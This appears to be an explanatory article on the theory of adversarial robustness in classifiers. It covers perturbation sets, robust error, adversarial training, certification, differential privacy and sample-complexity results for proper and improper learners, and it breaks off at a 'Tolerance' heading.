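# Robustness to manipulated inputs at test time, and what it costs in training data, accuracy and privacy

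## What does it mean to learn a predictor that resists manipulated inputs?

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule, learned from examples, that assigns a label to each new input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or "normal" or "abnormal" to a medical scan. The classifier is robust at test time if its labels stay correct when an adversary alters those inputs within stated limits. Accuracy on ordinary inputs does not imply robustness. Classifiers that rarely mislabel unaltered images can mislabel nearly every deliberately altered one, even when a person comparing the two versions sees no difference. Making a classifier robust may also require more training examples, reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, or weaken the privacy of the people whose records were used to train it. A large body of theoretical work examines how large these effects are.

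### An altered image

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) explains the term "adversarial example" with a photograph of a panda that an image-recognition network labels correctly. The adversarial example is a second image, so close to the first that the two look identical, that the network labels wrongly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced such an image for GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, by shifting pixel values by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image encoding. Their method, the fast gradient sign method, computes for every pixel whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's loss, the numerical penalty for a wrong answer. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount r in the direction that raises the loss.

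Such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across coordinates. A linear classifier multiplies each of the p coordinates of an input by a weight, adds up the products and classifies the input by the sign of the total. If an adversary moves every coordinate by r in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by r times the sum of the absolute weights, or r·m·p when the average absolute weight is m. The effect grows with p even though no coordinate moves by more than r. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has p = 784, so r = 0.25 shifts the total by 196 times the average absolute weight. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits easily.

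Random noise of the same size does far less harm, because its effects in different coordinates mostly cancel. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of digits. The images were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Deliberately chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the targeted classifiers to zero. A classifier can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail against an adversary.

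### Test time and training time

An adversary can also attack earlier, by corrupting the data from which the classifier learns. In its official terminology, the US standards agency NIST calls attacks on the training stage "poisoning" and attacks that alter the inputs of a finished classifier "evasion" (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). For example, changing a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed-limit sign is evasion, while adding mislabelled emails to the archive that trains a spam filter is poisoning. A backdoor attack combines the two, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to the inputs they want the classifier to get wrong.

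Robustness at test time concerns only evasion, in which an adversary manipulates the inputs to a predictor after training. The learner trains on a random sample that the adversary has not altered, a condition Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) stress at the start of *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. A defence against evasion need not help against attacks on the training data, or vice versa.

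The study of evasion predates deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could trick linear spam filters without making the message much harder to read. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail; in 2005 they began to hide their text inside attached images. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image-recognition networks and gave adversarial examples their name. In one set of trials, they altered randomly chosen pictures so that the network AlexNet classified every one as an ostrich. Networks trained on entirely different examples also misclassified a relatively large share of the same altered images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. *Towards Deep Learning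 Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) then combined attack and defence in a single optimisation problem and derived from it a method for training more robust networks.

### Learning from random examples

The usual mathematical model of learning is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It assumes an unknown probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, +1 or −1. The learner receives n independent random pairs from D and outputs a predictor h. The standard error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a fresh pair from D, and its standard accuracy is one minus that error.

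Theorists judge the learner against a class H of candidate classifiers. Two such classes, thresholds and halfspaces, are simple enough to work through by hand. A threshold labels a real number x as +1 if x ≥ t and as −1 otherwise, for some number t. A halfspace divides p-dimensional space with a flat boundary and labels points +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The label is the sign of w·x + b, where w is a weight vector and b is an offset.

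In the realizable case, some classifier in H has error zero, and the learner must output a predictor with error at most α. In the agnostic case, no such classifier is assumed to exist, and the predictor's error must be at most α above the lowest error in H. The learner may fail with probability at most β, because a random sample may be unrepresentative. The sample complexity is the smallest sample size n at which some learner meets this requirement for every distribution D.

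Thresholds show where such numbers come from. Suppose that a true threshold labels everything correctly and that the learner puts its own threshold anywhere between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. Consider two intervals, each of probability α, immediately to the left and right of the true threshold. If at least one example lands in each interval, the learner's threshold lies in one of them and its error is at most α. All n examples miss a given interval with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−αn), so the learner's error exceeds α with probability at most 2e^(−αn). This is at most β when n is at least ln(2/β)/α, which means 74 examples suffice for α = β = 0.05.

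The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d measures the richness of a class H by the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. A threshold can label a single point either way, but given two points it can never label the left one +1 and the right one −1, so thresholds have d = 1. Halfspaces in the plane can produce all eight labellings of the three corners of a triangle, but they cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any set of four points, so they have d = 3. On a square, for example, no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. In p dimensions, halfspaces have d = p + 1. By a classical theorem, a class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite. The number of examples needed is of order (d + log(1/β))/α in the realizable case and (d + log(1/β))/α² in the agnostic case.

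### Perturbation sets and robust error

Modeling the adversary requires only one addition, a perturbation set U(x) for each input x, which contains the inputs the adversary may substitute for x. In work on images, U(x) is often the set of all points in which no pixel differs from x by more than r. Other work limits the ordinary straight-line distance from x instead. U(x) need not be a ball. Biggio and Roli point out that someone who disguises malicious software has to keep it working, so there U(x) would contain only edits that preserve what the program does. In every case, the correct label remains that of the original x.

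The robust error of a predictor h is

R(h) = P[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ],

where (x, y) is a random pair from D. One bad point in U(x) is enough for x to count as an error, whether or not a real attacker would find it. The definition therefore covers an adversary who knows everything about h. If U(x) contains only x itself, robust error and standard error coincide; if it contains x among other points, robust error can only be larger or equal. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, set the two definitions side by side in just this way. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error, though experiments estimate it by running a fixed set of attacks, and an attack that misses a bad point makes the predictor look better than it is.

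Suppose six points on a line are equally likely, with 1, 2 and 4 labeled −1 and 7, 9 and 10 labeled +1. The adversary can move a point by up to r = 1, and the classifier is the threshold at t = 4.5.

| Point x | True label | Label at x | Perturbation set U(x) | Labels within U(x) | Robust error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 to 2 | all −1 | no |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 to 3 | all −1 | no |
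| 4 | −1 | −1 | 3 to 5 | +1 from 4.5 upwards | yes |
| 7 | +1 | +1 | 6 to 8 | all +1 | no |
| 9 | +1 | +1 | 8 to 10 | all +1 | no |
| 10 | +1 | +1 | 9 to 11 | all +1 | no |

The standard error is 0, but the robust error is 1/6 because the adversary can move the point at 4 to 4.5. A threshold above 5 and no higher than 6 would make both errors 0, so the robust error here comes from the choice of classifier. With r = 2, the perturbation sets of 4 and 7 overlap between 5 and 6, so for any threshold the adversary can cause an error on at least one of the two points.

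The realizable and agnostic cases are defined as in standard learning, but with robust error in place of standard error. Learning is robustly realizable if some classifier in H has zero robust error. The six points meet this condition at r = 1 but not at r = 2, although they are realizable in the ordinary sense in both cases.

For halfspaces, we can check robustness using geometry instead of the table. If the adversary may move x by a straight-line distance of up to r, a halfspace is robustly correct at x when x is on the correct side and more than r from the boundary. If the adversary may instead move each coordinate by up to r, the score y(w·x + b) must exceed r times the sum of the absolute weights, the same quantity that made the classifier of 3s and 7s fail. These distances also allow finer measures of robustness than a yes or no at each point.

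### Learners that aim at robustness

A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any function, such as the majority vote of several members. The distinction hardly matters when voting over thresholds on a line, because the majority vote of three thresholds is the middle one. But the majority vote of three halfspaces in the plane can have a zigzag boundary, in which case it is not a halfspace.

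Empirical risk minimisation, a simple proper method for ordinary learning, chooses the classifier in H with the fewest errors on the training set. Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) chooses the one with the fewest robust errors. On the six points, the ordinary rule allows any threshold above 4 and up to 7, including the fragile one at 4.5, whereas RERM at r = 1 allows only those above 5 and up to 6. However, Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 on which RERM and every other proper learner fail. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) prove that, in the realizable case, improper learners can learn robustly from no more examples than ordinary learning needs, up to constant factors.

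Nobody can carry out RERM exactly for a large neural network, and adversarial training is the practical approximation. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, z, y), with the maximum over z in U(x),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L for its loss. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. To approximate the maximum they use projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign step several times and, whenever a step leaves U(x), returns to the nearest point inside it. The training procedure then updates θ on the altered input as if it were an ordinary example.

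This differs from RERM in that the loss is a smooth stand-in for the count of errors, and the attack may miss the worst point in U(x). To test the attack, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it kept reaching nearly the same loss. This suggests that a much worse point would be hard to find by similar methods, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

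Adversarial training still produced large gains. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on single-step perturbations. The 2017 method reached more than 89% accuracy under much stronger attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Later attacks broke many rival defences, and Hanneke and Shaeiri say that adversarial training has arguably had the greatest practical success of any defence.

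### Differential privacy

Privacy puts a different demand on the learner. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, asked what an algorithm can learn if its output may not depend too heavily on any single training example. Differential privacy makes this exact. A randomised learner A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and every set E of possible outputs,

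P[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

The number ε limits the factor by which one person's record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small amount by which the probability may exceed that limit. Researchers call differential privacy pure when δ = 0 and approximate when δ is positive.

*An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) restates the condition as a limit on how accurately an attacker who sees the output can guess which of the two training sets produced it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an attacker whose error rate is the same for both training sets must be wrong at least 47.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

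Privacy and test-time robustness are both forms of stability, but they concern changes to different inputs. *The unstable formula theorem revisited via algorithms* (2022) describes private learning as robust to small changes in its input, which is the whole training set. Test-time robustness concerns changes to a single query after training has ended. *Private Center Points and Learning of Halfspaces* (2019) explains that a private learner has to be accurate only on typical random samples, but its privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, even ones that no classifier in the class fits.

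The six points show that a learner can be robust without being private. Suppose it always places the threshold halfway between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one, which gives 5.5. That threshold has no robust error on these points at r = 1. If the example at 4 is replaced with one at 5, the threshold becomes 6. The outcome "5.5" therefore has probability 1 on the first dataset and 0 on the second, so the inequality holds only if δ is at least 1, which gives no privacy. A private learner whose output depends on its data has to randomise, so that neighbouring datasets lead to nearly the same distribution of thresholds. *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that must be both private and robust to perturbed queries.

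## Which numbers describe how robust a predictor is?

A robust error of 5% means little unless we know which changes the adversary may make. When U(x) is a ball around x, we specify it by its radius r and a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The Euclidean norm, or 2-norm, is the straight-line length of the change. The maximum norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, and the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates.

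### Radius and norm

For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the largest safe radius at each input. Suppose that a halfspace without an offset labels x correctly by the sign of w·x. If the adversary adds a change e to x, the score changes by w·e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·e is at most the length of e times ‖w‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The adversary reaches this limit by moving x straight towards the boundary. With a Euclidean radius of r, they can bring the score closer to zero by r‖w‖₂ and no more, so the label cannot change as long as

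r < |w·x| / ‖w‖₂.

An adversary who may move each coordinate by up to r can shift the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights, as with the 3s and 7s. That sum is the 1-norm of w, written ‖w‖₁, so the condition becomes

r < |w·x| / ‖w‖₁.

With an offset b, w·x + b replaces w·x in both formulas.

If w = (3, −4) and x = (5, 2), the score is 15 − 8 = 7, while ‖w‖₂ = 5 and ‖w‖₁ = 7. The safe radius is therefore 7/5 = 1.4 for Euclidean changes and 7/7 = 1 for per-coordinate changes. The Euclidean adversary reaches the boundary at (4.16, 3.12) and the per-coordinate adversary at (4, 3), where the score is 12 − 12 = 0. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) also covers an adversary with a limit on the total change. The denominator is then the largest absolute weight, which gives a radius of 7/4 = 1.75 here. These are all special cases of a general formula that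 *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits to Melachrinoudis (1997).

The choice of norm matters more as the number of coordinates grows. If all p weights have the same absolute value, ‖w‖₁ is √p times ‖w‖₂, so for an image of 784 pixels the Euclidean safe radius is 28 times the per-pixel one. Results from papers that use different norms are therefore hard to compare. On CIFAR10, *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) allows each of the 3,072 pixel values to change by up to 8/255, whereas *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) usually allows a Euclidean change of 36/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean change of about 1.74, which is about twelve times the limit in the second paper.

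Radii also depend on the units of the data. Multiplying all inputs by ten makes every safe radius ten times as large, which is why Ghazi and colleagues confine their inputs to a ball of radius 1. A small radius excludes changes that people would consider harmless. Slightly rotating a photograph or adding a little fog can alter many pixels substantially without changing what the photograph shows. The radius r also does not describe how often the adversary acts. R(h) assumes an attack on every query, and a separate parameter, the fraction γ of honest queries, describes milder settings.

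### A gap between two radii

Nobody knows exactly how much an image can change before its label is in doubt, so the choice of the radius r is somewhat arbitrary. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner argue in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2023) that demanding near-optimal error at such a precise radius makes little sense. A learner can work with two radii instead.

Ghazi and colleagues call a learner (r, r′)-robust if it outputs a predictor with robust error at most α at radius r′, assuming that some classifier in H has zero robust error at a larger radius r. Their main case is r′ = 0.9r. When r′ = 0, the predictor needs only standard accuracy.

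The six points on a line show why the gap helps. The largest negative example is 4 and the smallest positive one is 7, so at radius 1.4 a threshold has zero robust error only if it is above 5.4 and at most 5.6. At r′ = 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, it need only be above 5.26 and at most 5.74, a range more than twice as wide. In general, the assumption at radius r guarantees a range at least 2(r − r′) wide. If r′ = r, the range can be arbitrarily narrow, so the learner may have to place its threshold with arbitrary precision.

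The same happens with halfspaces. Suppose all inputs lie in the unit ball and a weight vector of length 1 classifies them with margin r. Switching to another weight vector of length 1 within distance r − r′ changes each score by at most r − r′, so the margin is still at least r′. A private learner can therefore add some noise to the weights without losing robustness at r′. When r′ = r, as Ghazi and colleagues point out, proper robust learning is as hard as properly learning halfspaces in general. No finite number of examples is then enough for a differentially private proper learner.

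The tolerance τ expresses the gap between the two radii as a fraction of the smaller one. Ashtiani and colleagues require that the learner's robust error at radius r be at most α above the lowest robust error in H at radius (1 + τ)r. If the smaller radius is 0.9 times the larger, τ is 1/9, or about 11%. This definition also covers the agnostic case, and some simple training methods that can fail without tolerance have guarantees under it.

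A tolerant learner has a weaker guarantee when the classes are only just far enough apart. On the six points, some threshold has zero robust error at radius 1.4. With τ = 0.1, however, the learner is compared with the best threshold at radius 1.54, where the perturbation sets of 4 and 7 overlap and every threshold has a robust error of at least 1/6. The learner may therefore have a robust error of up to 1/6 + α at radius 1.4.

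### Robustness to most perturbations

Worst-case robustness counts an input as an error if the predictor is wrong on even one point in U(x). Robey and colleagues relax this by choosing a probability distribution over the perturbations, such as the uniform one, and counting an input as an error only if the predictor is wrong on more than a fraction ρ of them. For example, with the threshold at 4.5 and r = 1, the perturbations of the point at 4 run from 3 to 5, and the predictor is wrong on a quarter of them. That point is an error for ρ = 0.1 but not for ρ = 0.3.

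A related measure, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that a random perturbation fails to fool the classifier. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) use it in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* and credit it to Webb and colleagues (2018). On the six points, it is 75% for the point at 4 and 100% for the others, an average of 95.8%. To raise it, Zhang and colleagues modify adversarial training to give altered examples less weight the higher their loss, which keeps rare extreme cases from dominating.

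Robey and colleagues show that, for a halfspace and Euclidean changes, allowing a fraction ρ of failures is equivalent to replacing r with a smaller distance. For p = 784 and ρ = 0.01, that distance is only about 0.08r, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel. A halfspace that withstands 99% of the changes in a ball may therefore have less than a tenth of the margin it needs to withstand all of them.

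This relaxation can also reduce the number of training examples needed. For any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, Robey and colleagues construct a class for which worst-case robust learning needs a number of examples proportional to log(1/ρ₀). The relaxed version needs only a constant number when ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, as ordinary learning does. The saving grows without limit as ρ₀ shrinks, but the class depends on ρ₀, so the result does not imply a saving for every class.

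For some classes, the relaxation does not help proper learners. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that for every ρ below 1 there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn at level ρ. They build it from balls that do not overlap. In each ball, all classifiers are wrong on the same region, which covers exactly a fraction ρ of the ball. Each classifier is also wrong on its own tiny regions in some of the balls, which raises its error there just above ρ. Because these tiny regions do not overlap, the classifiers cannot label even two points in every possible way. Yet their robust errors can form every possible pattern across the balls, and a proper learner cannot tell from a limited sample which pattern to choose.

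A gap solves this problem too. If the learner's error at level ρ only has to come close to the best error at a stricter level ρ* < ρ, Raman and colleagues show that a version of RERM succeeds with a number of examples of order

[d/(ρ − ρ*)² · log(1/((ρ − ρ*)α)) + log(1/β)] / α².

The factor 1/(ρ − ρ*)² is large when the gap between ρ and ρ* is narrow. For ρ = 0.05 and ρ* = 0.01, it is 625. Ordinary RERM meets a similar guarantee relative to the best worst-case robust error in the class, which corresponds to ρ* = 0.

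Even a network trained to withstand random perturbations can fail against an attacker. Robey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10 to reduce its average loss on the worst of many randomly sampled perturbations. It classified 88.55% of test images correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations, but its accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack was 0.71%. An adversarially trained network scored 82.32% and 47.07% on the same two measures.

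Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they compared 13 training methods in *PRBench*. A CIFAR10 network with standard training was right on 97.64% of random perturbations at radius 0.03 but on no images under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Adversarial training raised these figures to 99.63% and 46.34%, whereas training on random perturbations left accuracy under the strongest attacks at or near zero.

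The ranking of methods can depend on which images researchers count. PRBench includes only images that the network classifies correctly before any change. On those images, at ρ = 0.01, the method of Robey and colleagues scores 92.56% and adversarial training scores 98.01%, the reverse of the order that Robey and colleagues reported. Multiplying these scores by the networks' standard accuracies, 89.91% and 83.83%, gives about 83% and 82% of all test images, which restores the reported order.

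### What counts as a successful attack

The robust error R(h) compares the predictor's output on an altered input z with the label of the original input x. Other authors count an attack as successful if it changes the output, so that h(z) ≠ h(x), or if h(z) differs from the true label of z. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) call these three the corrupted-instance, prediction-change and error-region definitions, respectively.

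Suppose the true label is +1 for inputs of 5.5 or more and −1 for smaller inputs, and r = 1. The table shows whether an attack can succeed against each of two predictors, one that always outputs the true label and one that always outputs −1.

| Predictor | Original x and its label | Output differs from the label of x | Output changes | Output differs from the true label of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
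| Threshold at 5.5 | 5 (−1) | yes | yes | no |
| Always −1 | 5 (−1) | no | no | yes |
| Always −1 | 7 (+1) | yes | no | yes |

In the top row, the adversary moves 5 to 5.8, where +1 is the correct answer. A perfect predictor can therefore have a large robust error under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions, but never under the error-region definition. The always −1 predictor is useless, yet it is perfectly robust under the prediction-change definition because its output never changes.

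The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree when no allowed change alters the true label, as is usually the case for tiny changes to photographs. The prediction-change definition agrees with them if the predictor is also correct on all the original inputs.

Elsewhere the choice of measure can change the conclusions. Diochnos and colleagues also measure robustness as the average distance to the nearest successful attack, which doesn't require fixing a radius in advance. They apply it to rules on random strings of bits that answer "yes" exactly when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires two such bits and the learned rule requires these and 18 others. An adversary needs to flip about ten bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, so the rule looks robust by the prediction-change measure. It looks fragile by the error-region measure, because flipping about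 one bit on average is enough to reach a string on which the two rules disagree.

Sample complexity can also differ. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) show in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* that, under the error-region definition, robustly learning halfspaces on Gaussian inputs can require a number of examples exponential in p, while ordinary learning requires only polynomially many. In such high-dimensional spaces, even a small region of errors lies within a modest distance of almost every input, so a robust learner has to make its standard error extremely small.

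### Measured and certified accuracy

Whatever the definition, computing a neural network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Researchers instead compute upper and lower bounds. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the test set, because attacks can miss manipulations that would fool the network. A certificate proves that no manipulation within the allowed radius fools the network, so certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are both correct and certified, is a lower bound. If attacks fool a network on 50 of 100 test images, and it is correct and certified on 40 others, its robust accuracy on those 100 images is between 40% and 50%.

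The upper bound that an attack gives on robust accuracy can be very loose. When Zhang and colleagues tested the training method of Robey and colleagues, the network's accuracy was 41.79% under a ten-step projected gradient descent attack, 33.45% with twenty steps and 0% under a stronger attack. Judged by the ten-step attack alone, the network would have seemed nearly as robust as some adversarially trained networks.

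For halfspaces, the margin formulas give exact certificates. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) extends the idea to networks of rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of the input space. If the decision boundary is closer to x than the edge of x's region is, the linear formula gives the exact safe radius. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a safe radius, though perhaps not the largest.

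Another method limits how fast a network's outputs can change. A network is 1-Lipschitz if its vector of class scores never moves further than its input does, in Euclidean distance. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2 times the size of the perturbation. Prach and Lampert therefore certify an image against perturbations of size up to r if the correct class leads every other class by more than √2·r. At r = 36/255, the required lead is about 0.2. This check evaluates the network only once, but it misses inputs that are robust despite a smaller lead.

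Randomised smoothing works with ordinary networks. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and outputs the most frequent label. If the two most frequent labels have probabilities P₁ and P₂, the prediction cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(P₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1/8, P₁ = 0.9 and P₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.16. Since the probabilities are unknown, the method has to estimate them, usually from several thousand evaluations per input, and the certificate holds only with high probability. Differential privacy can supply certificates of a similar kind.

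The local Lipschitz constant of a score f around x also measures smoothness. It is the smallest L for which |f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖₂ for all z and z′ in a given ball around x. If the label is the sign of f and the ball has radius r, the label cannot change within the ball when |f(x)| > Lr. For the linear score w·x, L is ‖w‖₂ everywhere, which gives the Euclidean margin formula again. A small L is not enough by itself, because halving all the scores halves L without changing any label. A constant score has L = 0 but gives every input the same label.

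## Why can training on perturbed examples fail?

In ordinary learning, empirical risk minimisation needs nearly as few examples as the best possible method. It does so because of uniform convergence, which means that once the number of examples n is large compared with the VC dimension d, the training error of every classifier in H is close to its true error. Uniform convergence can fail for RERM, the robust version of empirical risk minimisation that adversarial training approximates.

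Whether RERM succeeds depends on how many patterns the robust errors of classifiers in H can form. These patterns have their own VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples on which the classifiers can have robust errors in every possible combination. If this dimension is finite, RERM succeeds with a number of examples proportional to it. However, Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that it can be arbitrarily large even when d = 1.

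### Errors in separate places

Suppose the inputs 10 and 20 both have the label +1, and the adversary can move each by up to r = 1. Each of the following four classifiers labels every number +1 except those listed.

| Classifier | Numbers labelled −1 | Robust error at 10? | Robust error at 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | no | no |
| B | 10.1 | yes | no |
| C | 20.1 | no | yes |
| D | 10.2 and 20.2 | yes | yes |

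The robust errors at 10 and 20 occur in all four combinations, but no pair of numbers can receive all four combinations of labels. Two exceptions in the same row always get the same label, and two in different rows never both get −1. Therefore d = 1.

The same construction works for any number m of inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap. It needs one classifier for each of the 2^m subsets of the inputs. Each classifier has an exception near every input in its subset, and no two classifiers share an exception. The VC dimension of the classifiers stays at 1, but the VC dimension of their robust errors is at least m.

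### A class that defeats every proper learner

Now take six inputs, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, all labeled +1. For each of the 15 pairs of inputs, the class contains one classifier that has its own exception near each input in the pair and is robust at the other four. The data distribution is uniform over four of the six inputs, and the learner does not know which four. One classifier has zero robust error, because its exceptions are near the two inputs that never occur. All 15 classifiers have perfect standard accuracy, because they label the six inputs themselves correctly.

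Suppose the training sample consists of 10 and 20. The six classifiers with exceptions near two of the inputs 30, 40, 50 and 60 have no robust error on it. Two of these four inputs occur in the distribution, but the sample does not show which. If every pair is equally likely, each of the six classifiers has a robust error of 0 with probability 1/6, 1/4 with probability 2/3, and 1/2 with probability 1/6. The average is 1/4, and a classifier with exceptions near 10 or 20 would have a higher average.

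A larger sample would solve this small problem, but for any sample size n, Montasser and colleagues construct a larger problem on which proper learners can still fail. It has 3n inputs, classifiers that each have robust errors at exactly n of them, and distributions that are each uniform over 2n of them. A sample of size n leaves at least n inputs in the distribution unseen. Wherever a proper learner puts its n robust errors, each falls on an input in the distribution with probability at least 1/2, so the average robust error is at least (n/2)/(2n) = 1/4. For some distribution, the robust error must then exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise the average would be below 1/7 + (6/7)(1/8) = 1/4.

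Combining infinitely many such groups of inputs, one for each n, gives a single class that rules out every sample size. Each classifier has its exceptions in one group and labels the original inputs of all other groups −1, which makes it useless there. The combined class still has d = 1, so ordinary learning needs only about log(1/β)/α examples. But proper robust learning is impossible with any number of examples, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier for each of the distributions in question.

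The function that labels everything +1 would also be perfectly robust on these distributions, but it is not in the class. Adding it would give a proper learner a safe choice. RERM might still not choose it, because it has the same robust error on the sample as every classifier whose exceptions are near unseen inputs.

### Why a vote can succeed

A majority vote of any three of the 15 classifiers solves the six-input problem. No two classifiers share an exception, so at most one of the three votes −1 on any number, and the majority is always +1. The vote therefore has no robust errors, although each classifier alone has them at two inputs. An adversary could fool the vote only with a single perturbation that fools at least two of the three classifiers.

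Montasser gives a general form of this argument in the realizable case. Let h_S be the classifier that RERM produces from a random training sample S. For a single classifier, the average robust error is

E over (x, y) and S of [ max over z in U(x) of 1{h_S(z) ≠ y} ],

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the worst case this stays above a positive constant however large n is. Choosing z before drawing S gives a different quantity,

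E over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of P_S(h_S(z) ≠ y) ],

which is at most of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. The reason is that a rule that replaces each x with one particular z, fixed before training, turns robust learning into ordinary learning. RERM fits these altered examples too, so ordinary theory limits its errors on them. For most test examples, no perturbation therefore fools more than a small share of the classifiers.

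Some classes contain a good substitute for the majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe these classes with the projection number κ, the smallest integer ≥ 2 with the following property. For any finite collection of classifiers from H, some classifier in H agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/κ of them disagree with it. Thresholds have κ = 2, because the middle threshold reproduces the vote. The 15 classifiers above have κ of at least 15, because only one of them disagrees with the majority at any exception, yet none agrees with it everywhere. When κ is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a proper robust learner that needs on the order of (κd log κ + log(1/β))/α examples in the realizable case.

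### Building the vote by boosting

Montasser and colleagues also gave an improper learner that works for every class with finite d and every choice of perturbation sets. It uses boosting, which builds a vote by repeatedly adding a classifier that does well where earlier ones did badly.

Their analysis relies on the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of classifiers and inputs. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers in H for which every combination of labels occurs at some input. Thresholds have d* = 1, because a number between two thresholds gets +1 from the lower one and −1 from the higher one, and no number gets the reverse. For halfspaces, d* is proportional to d, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

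In the realizable case, the learner works as follows:

1. It runs RERM on every subset of the training data of a certain size, proportional to d. This produces a finite pool of classifiers.
2. It adds every allowed perturbation of every training input to the data, with the original label. There may be infinitely many, but if exactly the same pool classifiers are wrong on two of them, the learner needs only one. The dual VC dimension limits how many distinct points remain.
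3. It assigns weights to these points, picks a pool classifier with a weighted error below 1/3, increases the relative weight of the points on which that classifier is wrong, and repeats. Ordinary learning theory guarantees that the pool always contains a suitable classifier. Eventually at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right on every point, and therefore on every perturbation of every training input.
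4. It keeps a selection of these classifiers whose size is proportional to d*. A suitable selection lowers the share of correct votes by less than 1/18 at any point, so the share stays above 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2.

The resulting vote has no robust errors on the training data. That alone guarantees little, since RERM achieves the same. The advantage of the vote is that a small part of the data determines it completely: about d examples for each of about d* classifiers. The remaining examples then serve as a test. If k of the n examples determine a predictor that has no robust errors on the sample, its robust error is at most

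(k ln n + ln(1/β)) / (n − k)

with probability at least 1 − β. The term k ln n accounts for the many ways to choose the k examples. With k proportional to d·d*, it is enough for n to be of order

(d·d*/α) · log(d·d*/α) + log(1/β)/α.

For d = 10 and the largest possible d* of 2,047, d·d* is 20,470. The 2026 bounds, which are linear in d and do not contain d*, have superseded this result. The 2019 learner was also impractical because it runs RERM on the order of n^d times. The 2019 paper suggested trying simpler ensembles such as bagging, which trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

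### Tolerance

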